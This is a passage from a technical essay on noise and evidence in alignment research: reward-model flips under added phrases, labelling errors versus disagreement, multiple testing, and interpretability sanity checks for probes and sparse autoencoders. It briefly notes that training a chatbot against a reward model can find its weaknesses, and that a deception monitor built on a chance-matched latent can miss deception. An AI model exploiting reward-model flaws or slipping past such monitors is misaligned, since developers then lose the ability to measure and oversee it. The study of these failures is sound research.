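The researchers got better results by leaving the activations unchanged and learning a correction to the final score from the SAE latents. In the Llama-based model, the correction repaired 81.3% of the flips caused by added phrases, and the model still ranked 96.1% of unaltered pairs correctly. The correction repaired only 20.5% of the flips caused by paraphrasing, which spreads changes over many words.

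The researchers searched for wording that would flip each preference, so their results don't show how often ordinary text flips one. But training a chatbot to get high scores is also a search, and it can find the same weaknesses.

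## Telling labelling mistakes from differences of opinion

If a pair of answers has only one label, nobody can tell whether a dissenting labeller made a mistake or holds a different opinion. To find out, a developer needs repeat labels from the same people, many labels for the same pair, a record of who gave each label, and the labellers' reasons. Each can rule out an explanation that the others leave open.

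### Asking the same person again

Suppose labellers see some pairs a second time a few weeks later. They give the same answer as before 90% of the time, while two different labellers agree on only 65% of the same pairs. To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from slips, assume that everyone has a settled view of every pair and picks the other answer by mistake with probability $e$, independently each time. One person's two answers match if both are slips or neither is:

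$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.90.$$

This gives $e \approx 0.053$, an error rate of about 5%.

Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which two people hold different settled views. Where they hold the same view, their answers match 90% of the time, just as one person's do. Where their views differ, their answers match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. So

$$0.90\,(1-d) + 0.10\,d = 0.65,$$

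and $d$ is about 31%. Slips alone would make two people disagree on 10% of pairs, but they disagree on 35%. Four fifths of those disagreements fall on pairs where the two people hold different views. Someone who had no repeat labels and blamed every disagreement on slips would put the error rate at 23%.

Remembered answers can make this estimate too high. If people answer half the repeats from memory, mistakes included, their fresh judgements match their first ones only 80% of the time. The error rate is then 11%, and two people hold different views on 25% of pairs. For mistakes to explain all the disagreement, people would have to answer 71% of the repeats from memory. A longer gap between the two rounds reduces this problem. Swapping the order of the answers in each pair does too, and it also exposes anyone who always picks the one shown first.

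Harder items can distort the estimate of how often people's views differ, in either direction. Suppose nobody makes mistakes on the easy half of the pairs, but on the hard half people match their own earlier answer only 80% of the time. If two people's views differ on 20% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, overall self-agreement is still 90% and agreement between people is still 65%, but views differ on 35% of pairs, not the estimated 31%. If the developer had repeated only the hard pairs and compared the 80% self-agreement on those with the 65% agreement between people on all pairs, the estimate would have dropped to 25%.

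Few public data sets allow this test, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the cases were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their own cases. The average gap over all cases was 23.7 points, which fits the 56% figure better than the 20% one. Neither percentage is an error rate for comparisons, since someone who scores everything 20 points lower one day still ranks the answers in the same order.

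A labeller who answers consistently may still have misunderstood the instructions. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can give the same labels on a repeat test and still disagree with the other, even if they would agree on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

### Collecting many labels for the same pair

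Collecting many labels for the same pair shows how evenly people are split. If everyone shares a view and slips 5% of the time, 50 labels will typically include two or three for the other answer. Ten or more would occur on fewer than one pair in a thousand, so a split of 30 to 20 needs another explanation. People might really disagree, or the pair might be so confusing that they slip 40% of the time. If confusion is the cause, people who label the pair again would contradict their first answer 48% of the time.

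An influential early study of this kind, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), examined judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, a task that seems to have right answers. Disagreements persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw. The extra ratings rule out a small, unrepresentative group of labellers as the cause, and varying the context makes it less likely that people disagreed only because they lacked information. The disagreements could still reflect stable differences in how people understood the question.

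The raw percentage of agreement can also be misleading. Two people guessing at random between two answers agree half the time, so 65% agreement is only 15 points above chance. Kraus and Kroll recommend measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa for two labellers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If labellers choose the two answers equally often, 65% agreement gives a kappa of $0.15/0.50 = 0.3$, and the 90% self-agreement gives 0.8.

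### Keeping labeller identities and looking for groups

With a record of who gave each label, an analyst can check whether the same people keep taking the same side, even without knowing their professions. In the earlier example of specialists and novices, the longer answer wins half the time overall. But a person who judges two different pairs makes the same choice about length in both 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were choosing at random.

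Public opinion on a divisive question can have the same structure. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Opinion differed widely between groups, with 73% of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favouring equal treatment. A single score for the whole country would hide these differences and make it look undecided.

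But groups can easily appear by chance. If 200 people each label the same five pairs at random, about 600 of the 19,900 possible two-person combinations will agree on all five. The analyst should therefore form groups using some of each person's labels and check whether they predict the rest. Shuffling the names among the labels separately for each pair gives a null comparison, because it preserves how many people chose each option but removes any link between one person's choices on different pairs.

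### Asking for reasons

Even when people split into stable groups, the developer can't tell whether they disagree about the answers or about the task without looking at why they chose as they did. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into four classes: requests that leave too much open, response style, refusals to answer, and labelling errors. They found that most disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise.

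Kraus and Kroll suggest using the task to judge what disagreement means. Some tasks, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, have one right answer, so disagreement means somebody made a mistake. In others, such as describing an ambiguous image, guidelines can define the categories, but reasonable people will still differ on some items. In the most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, answers depend on personal beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement in the first kind of task and keep it in the other two.

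This is a sensible starting point, but it classifies whole tasks, and a single preference label often combines several. Someone choosing between two answers to a medical question judges their accuracy, which has a right answer, but also their tone, which is a matter of taste. Kraus and Kroll accept that annotators make mistakes on subjective tasks too. They recommend a small pilot study in which researchers check whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, unclear guidelines or personal judgement.

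When nobody has recorded labellers' reasons, researchers can try to infer them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two answers, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They call it a consensus when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. Human labellers chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and in 14.4% in another data set, PKU-SafeRLHF.

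Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. A consensus can rest on one principle out of 21, and the labellers may have cared about something the principles don't cover. The labellers also hadn't agreed to follow these principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misapplied a principle. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it went against the consensus in under 1% of pairs, but that consensus came from its own judgements. DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

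Three reward models trained on HH-RLHF went against the consensus in 21 to 23% of pairs, not far below the human rate. If the labellers had gone against it only through random slips, those slips should have largely averaged out in training. The reward models make errors of their own, but many of the human disagreements with the consensus probably followed a pattern that the models could learn, which could be a shared preference or a shared misunderstanding.

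### Data sets in which nearly half the labels look wrong

There is also evidence that many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public data sets.

| Data set | Source of labels | Labels flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
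| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Its standard method trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. Each label's threshold is the classifier's average confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. The method flags an example if the classifier's confidence in a different label exceeds that other label's threshold.

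This method can't tell error from dissent. Suppose every pair has one warm answer and one brisk one, 70% of people prefer warm answers, 30% prefer brisk ones, and nobody ever slips. If each label comes from a random person, the classifier will learn that a warm answer has a 70% chance of being the preferred one and a brisk answer 30%. The threshold for "preferred" is then

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

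Every warm answer that somebody rejected lies above this threshold, so the method flags it. By symmetry, it also flags every brisk answer that somebody preferred. It reports an error rate of 30%, although every flagged label correctly records what a member of the minority wanted.

The two highest figures may have another problem. Pan's count for HH-RLHF is 321,600, twice the 160,800 comparisons in the data set, so the team probably labelled each answer separately, good if it had won and bad if it had lost. But a good answer can lose to a better one. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answers are paired at random and the better one always wins, someone who knew an answer's quality but not what it was paired with would still guess a quarter of these labels wrong.

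A rate of 39% is also hard to reconcile with how well reward models predict HH-RLHF labels. If labellers had chosen the wrong answer at random in 39% of comparisons, a perfect model of their preferences could match only about 61% of the labels on new pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model that matched 68.2% of the labels on the helpfulness comparisons. Either the helpfulness half has far fewer errors than the harmlessness half, or many of the flagged labels are not random mistakes.

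*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the error rate below 0.1%, using a much narrower definition. Its training data include a rating of good, normal or bad for each answer, as well as which answer won. The paper removes a pair as logically inconsistent if the winner has a worse rating than the loser. If two annotators agree on the winner but one rates the loser normal and the other rates it bad, the paper calls this subjective ambiguity and keeps the pair.

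The distinction is useful because we can identify a contradiction within one record without a theory of what people want. But the 0.1% is weak evidence about human error, because GPT-4o supplied the quality ratings for general requests, and with only three grades, many pairs are tied and can't produce a contradiction. The paper's version of ambiguity also leaves out the most important disagreements, where people prefer different answers.

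### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels are neither mistakes nor opinions, because the labeller had no preference to report. They point to surveys in which adding an "I don't know" option changes the results dramatically. Other people form a preference only when asked, and it depends on how the question is worded. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

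People who have no preference on some pairs can match their own earlier answers as often as people who occasionally slip. In the worked example, the 90% match rate would also occur if people never slipped but chose at random on a fifth of the pairs. A third round of labels would not distinguish the two explanations, because all three answers would match on 85% of pairs under either one. A fourth round could, because a person's answers would split two against two on 1.5% of pairs if the cause were slips and on 7.5% if it were random choice.

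Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as failures of the task or of attention, and one as a real but unstable preference. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The 25 cases are 57% of a sample chosen for its inconsistency, so the figure doesn't show how often labels in general have no real preference behind them. The classification also depended on whether the content seemed to offer any basis for a preference, and a person might have had a reason the researchers didn't think of, such as growing tired of the same greeting.

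A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, and a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Three pairs are too few to estimate how much wording matters in general, but small shifts in how a person uses the scale can't easily explain differences this large.

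The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency would not simply cancel out. This difference may partly reflect the limits of the scale, because somebody who rates everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than somebody who rates requests around 50. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change may have come from removing lenient opinions along with careless ratings, and the researchers leave open whether excluding these annotators would improve a reward model.

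### What to do with each kind of disagreement

The right treatment depends on the cause, and each treatment discards something.

| Treatment | Suitable for | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop labels or give them less weight | Slips and absent preferences | Minority views that look like slips |
| Clarify the instructions | Different readings of the task | Judgements that the new instructions overrule |
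| Predict a distribution | Differences of opinion when identities are unknown | Who holds which view |
| Model groups | Stable groups with enough labels each | Differences within a group |

Dropping labels works well when the errors are known to be errors. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which ignores labels that conflict with those of similar answers. They tested it on the three data sets with few flagged labels, after deliberately reversing 20% of the training labels. The share of variance that the reward model explained rose from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer, and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The test doesn't show how the method would treat labels that reflect a minority opinion, which also conflict with those of similar answers.

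Treating labels that go against the majority as mistakes could discard many real opinions. If 70% of people favour one answer, 30% favour the other and everyone slips 5% of the time, about 89% of the minority labels express what the labeller thinks. Giving less weight to labellers who contradict themselves is safer than giving less weight to those who disagree with others, although the PluriHarms result suggests that even the safer method can shift the balance of opinion. A developer can also lose dissent before collecting any labels, through its choice of labellers. Buyl and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labellers was how far they agreed with its own researchers.

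Clearer instructions are the obvious remedy when people have understood "helpful" differently, but they can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

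Instructions can't remove the need for judgement either. In the data Buyl and colleagues studied, principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Adding principles covers more pairs but probably creates more conflicts, while narrowing them reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs without guidance. Whoever writes the instructions also settles some disagreements that the labellers would have settled differently. The developer may want that, but the labellers' resulting agreement is no longer evidence of what people prefer.

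Predicting a distribution avoids choosing a side during training. Like the categorical version of distributional preference learning, the reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns each answer a probability for every score, here from 1 to 9. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t).$$

An answer that half of people love and half hate could have most of its probability at scores of 1 and 9. But the paper ranks answers by their average score, which is 5 both for this answer and for one that everybody finds mediocre. It suggests that future work could subtract a penalty for spread. This would separate the two answers, but it has the same drawback for minorities as the cautious ranking that Siththaranjan and colleagues tried.

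Choosing a single winner has a similar drawback even when people don't disagree much. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, where people could accept several answers, the answers shown third had majority support on 73 of 107 prompts but won only 14. Part of that gap comes from how the study broke ties. If ties went to the answer shown first, and each decision to accept an answer were an independent coin flip weighted to the overall acceptance rate, the three positions would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts, close to the actual 57, 36 and 14.

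Still, some losing answers had real support. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted the winning answer, which gave practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who keeps only the winner would train the chatbot as if participants had rejected the second answer.

Modelling groups keeps more of this information if each group has enough labels and its members agree. In the survey of young Malaysians, a model that gave every Malay respondent the majority view of Malays would misrepresent about a quarter of them. Grouping people by how they answer instead of by ethnicity might reduce this error, but the developer would need many labels from each person. Chua and colleagues add that a model of several groups can still choose one answer per prompt. If everyone gets the same answer,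 somebody has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, and collecting more labels won't answer that question.

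## When the remainder really is noise: false patterns and the effect of selection

Someone who searches a remainder for long enough will find a pattern in it, even if none is there. Suppose an evaluator wants to know why an agent fails some of its runs, and splits the results in 40 independent ways, such as by server, time of day or length of prompt. If none of these conditions matters and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, two of the 40 splits will look significant on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is

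$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 87\%.$$

If the splits overlap, the average is still two, but the false alarms tend to come together and seem to confirm one another.

False positives can outnumber real effects. Suppose two of the 40 conditions do matter, and each test would detect a real effect 80% of the time. The search would then find an average of 1.6 real effects and 1.9 false ones.

### Safeguards against chance findings

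The simplest safeguard is to require stronger evidence when running more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tests needs a p-value of 0.125% or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but an effect the evaluator would have detected 80% of the time is now detected only about 34% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits someone who is willing to follow up a few false leads.

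Another safeguard is to search one part of the data and test whatever turns up on the rest. With 40 tests and no real effects, an average of 0.1 false findings would pass both stages. But splitting a fixed amount of data makes real effects harder to detect. The effect that had an 80% chance of detection in all the data has about a 51% chance in each half, and a 26% chance of passing both. In this example, Bonferroni correction produces fewer false findings and is more likely to detect the effect. Held-out data are more useful when nobody can count the tests, for example because the evaluator read through hundreds of transcripts until something stood out.

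Writing the prediction down before looking at the new data stops the evaluator from adjusting it to fit. For example, an evaluator who predicts that agents do worse on long prompts should record the direction of the effect, the length that counts as long, and the measure of success. Otherwise the evaluator could count the opposite effect, or one that appears only for very long prompts, as confirmation.

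Collecting new data of the same size is better still. In the example with two real effects, a second round of tests would leave, on average, 1.3 real findings and 0.1 false ones. The new data should vary whatever the claim is supposed to cover. More answers from the same trained model can confirm a quirk of that model. This is why Kirouane and Petrocheilos had to retrain theirs with new seeds to see that most of their accuracy effects were too small to trust.

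### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

These safeguards protect against chance, but a repeatable result may still not mean what the researcher thinks it means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested.

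The interpretability paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing. No correction would remove that effect, because it is real. The activations for a review that contains "awful" still differ from those for one that contains "wonderful", even after passing through random layers. It would be a mistake to conclude that the random network had computed the sentiment.

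To test for this, a researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

In comparisons with 100 random networks, the results depended on the property being predicted. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on random networks. In a third test, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token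 before the first layer, already reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its lead over the random networks grew in later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to establish a modest advantage. The choice of null comparison also matters, as it did for the covariance-matched vectors in tests of SAE error. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the other layers tests whether those layers did.

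### Latents that are easy to describe

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether marked words in other passages would activate the latent.

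For the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random networks when the networks had a single layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

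In the control, many latents in random networks responded to one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". This suggests they were tracking real patterns in the text, which a random network passes on. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader latents were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that training produced the latents. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

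Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, soft-frozen version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones, with 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance and 0.88 against 0.90 for interpretability.

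They say in their abstract that such baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. A random direction's similarity to the learned one would be close to 0, so the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for editing facts through latents fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6.

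The fully fixed version did match ordinary SAEs on one test. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best identified a concept such as a profession or a language, and at one setting its accuracy was 0.70 with either kind of SAE. They point out that some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands of them. A researcher who finds a latent that seems to track deception should therefore ask how good the best match would have been in an SAE with random directions.

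### Latents that appear with only one seed

If SAEs discover the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

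By this standard, the two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and the two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

A latent that appears in only one of two SAEs trained with different seeds isn't necessarily noise. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The other SAE may have missed that concept. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless, even though a match is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the seed.

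Later work suggests several reasons for the mismatch. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that SAEs trained with different seeds can describe the same structure with different axes, just as two maps of a town can use grids at different angles. In a simulation, 80 of 100 true features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself was reproducible. If real latents behave like this, a claim about one latent may not hold with a new seed even when a claim about the whole plane does. The simulation doesn't show how many real latents behave this way.

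Some SAEs may also have had too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents would reappear. Dictionary size matters too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93.3% of latents matched across five seeds in SAEs with only 15 latents.

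Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces much of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs across seeds to the way it was tested. The decoders started from the same directions in every run, so the runs were not independent repeats. The similarity measure also gave high scores to any directions that stayed close to the average activation. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem with Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, which all started from one seed. The shared seed probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

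### Interpretability scores that change with the examples

Researchers often compare SAE designs by how well a language model can describe their latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured how much these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. The study varied the text collection, the ten example passages drawn for each latent, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. It also compared three SAE designs.

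They used four scores. Simulation measures how well the description predicts the latent's strength, and detection how well it picks out passages that activate the latent. Fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right words within a passage. Purity measures whether the passages that activate the latent most strongly all express the described concept. For Pythia-160M, they divided the variance as follows, in percent:

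| Score | Text collection | Example draw | Describing model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The design of the SAE accounted for at most 2% of the variance in scores. On a larger model, Apertus-8B, the design's share reached 15% for detection but stayed at 3% or less for the other scores. Some of the variance from the text collection is legitimate, since a latent for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores were also unreliable between two collections of general web text.

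Most of the variance between draws probably isn't sampling noise, although it looks like it. The simulation scores, averaged over roughly 240 latents in each of the five draws, were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If chance had affected each latent separately, the standard deviation of these averages would have been about 0.02, but it was 0.24. Something must have shifted most of the latents together. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect the passages used for scoring, because one latent's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though its five descriptions were nearly identical.

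Detection scores behave more like ordinary noise. Their averages stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the scores of individual latents rose and fell. Only about 18% of the variance reflected lasting differences between latents. If the rest is independent from draw to draw, averaging 14 draws would raise that share to 75%, which the researchers regard as good reliability.

### Averaging cancels noise, but selection keeps it

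Even noise that nobody can predict or explain may do harm if someone uses the measurements to pick the best candidate. If 16 candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of those errors has a standard deviation of only 0.25. But the expected value of the largest error is 1.77, and it grows with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of the average error | Average size of the largest error |
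|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.24 |

A common way to improve a chatbot's answers is to generate several and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the true quality of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in their scores. The winning score will be 2.5 above average, but half of that is error. The winner's true quality is still 1.25 above average, though a perfect judge would have picked an answer 1.77 above average.

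For a more realistic error, take the ordinary reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which matched 68.2% of human choices on helpfulness. If quality and score are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the chance of ranking two answers correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

so 68.2% corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. Picking the best of 16 answers would then raise quality by $0.54 \times 1.77 = 0.96$ standard deviations. This treats every human choice as correct, so the reward model may be somewhat better than the figure suggests.

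Selection can make answers worse if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and score errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other eight are unusual, with a quality of −1 and score errors with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because few such answers were in the reward model's training data. The errors average zero in both groups. Picking an answer at random gives an average quality of −0.5. The highest-scoring answer is an unusual one about 82% of the time, so picking it gives an average quality of −0.82.

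Scoring the answers again would not help, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score. Labeling mistakes may have been random when people made them, but training turns them into fixed errors in the reward model. Averaging the scores of several reward models trained on different labels would cancel some of these errors, but not the ones the models share.

Reporting the best of many runs has the same effect. For the base model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested on AIME 2024, the best of ten runs would score about 36% on average, compared with 28.7% across all runs. In the interpretability study, the average simulation score over the five draws was 0.19. Reporting only the best draw would have raised it by 0.33, more than twice the largest gap between SAE designs (0.15).

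Noisy scores also make it hard to choose which latents to study. On three of the four scores, the top ten of 240 latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, which is fewer than one latent in common. A researcher who examined only the top ten would probably have studied a different set after another draw.

The remedy is to choose the model using one set of measurements and report its score from another. A new run of the winning model gives an unbiased estimate of its score, because luck in the first run has no influence on the second. The choice may still be poor, and only more precise measurements of all the candidates would improve it.

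### When to stop investigating

A lead is worth following if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent, exceeds the effort of investigating it. Suppose following up a suspicious split takes two days, and missing a real fault would do damage equivalent to 100 days of work. The evaluator should then investigate if the chance of a real fault is above 2%. In the example with 40 splits, two of them real, a significant result has a 46% chance of being real, so it is well worth investigating. If only one condition in 1,000 mattered, the same result would have a 1.6% chance of being real and would not be worth the two days.

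The harm from missed signals and false alarms varies widely in alignment work. Missing a signal before a release can expose millions of users to a flaw, as happened with GPT-4o after testers felt uneasy about it, whereas a false alarm then may waste only a few days. A false alarm does more harm in a published claim about how a model works, because other researchers may spend months building on it. It can also cause a missed signal. If a developer monitors for deception with a latent that matched the concept by chance, the monitor may fail to detect when the model deceives someone, and the developer may stop looking for a better one.

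It therefore makes sense to follow up weak leads privately but demand stronger evidence before publishing or relying on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, from its statistical requirements.

Checks that take little time and compute should come first. Shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations at random requires no retraining. Repeating the interpretability scores for Pythia-160M with five draws took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. Training another SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one processor. Retraining the language model itself enough times can be infeasible, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found.

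Before starting an expensive investigation, it helps to ask what the best possible result would change. In the earlier example of 500 benchmark questions, explaining every remaining difference between ten runs would barely improve the estimate of the model's general skill, so an evaluator who wants a better estimate should spend the money on more questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a few of those runs failed dangerously may still have reason to investigate, because a rare failure can matter a great deal while adding almost nothing to the variance.
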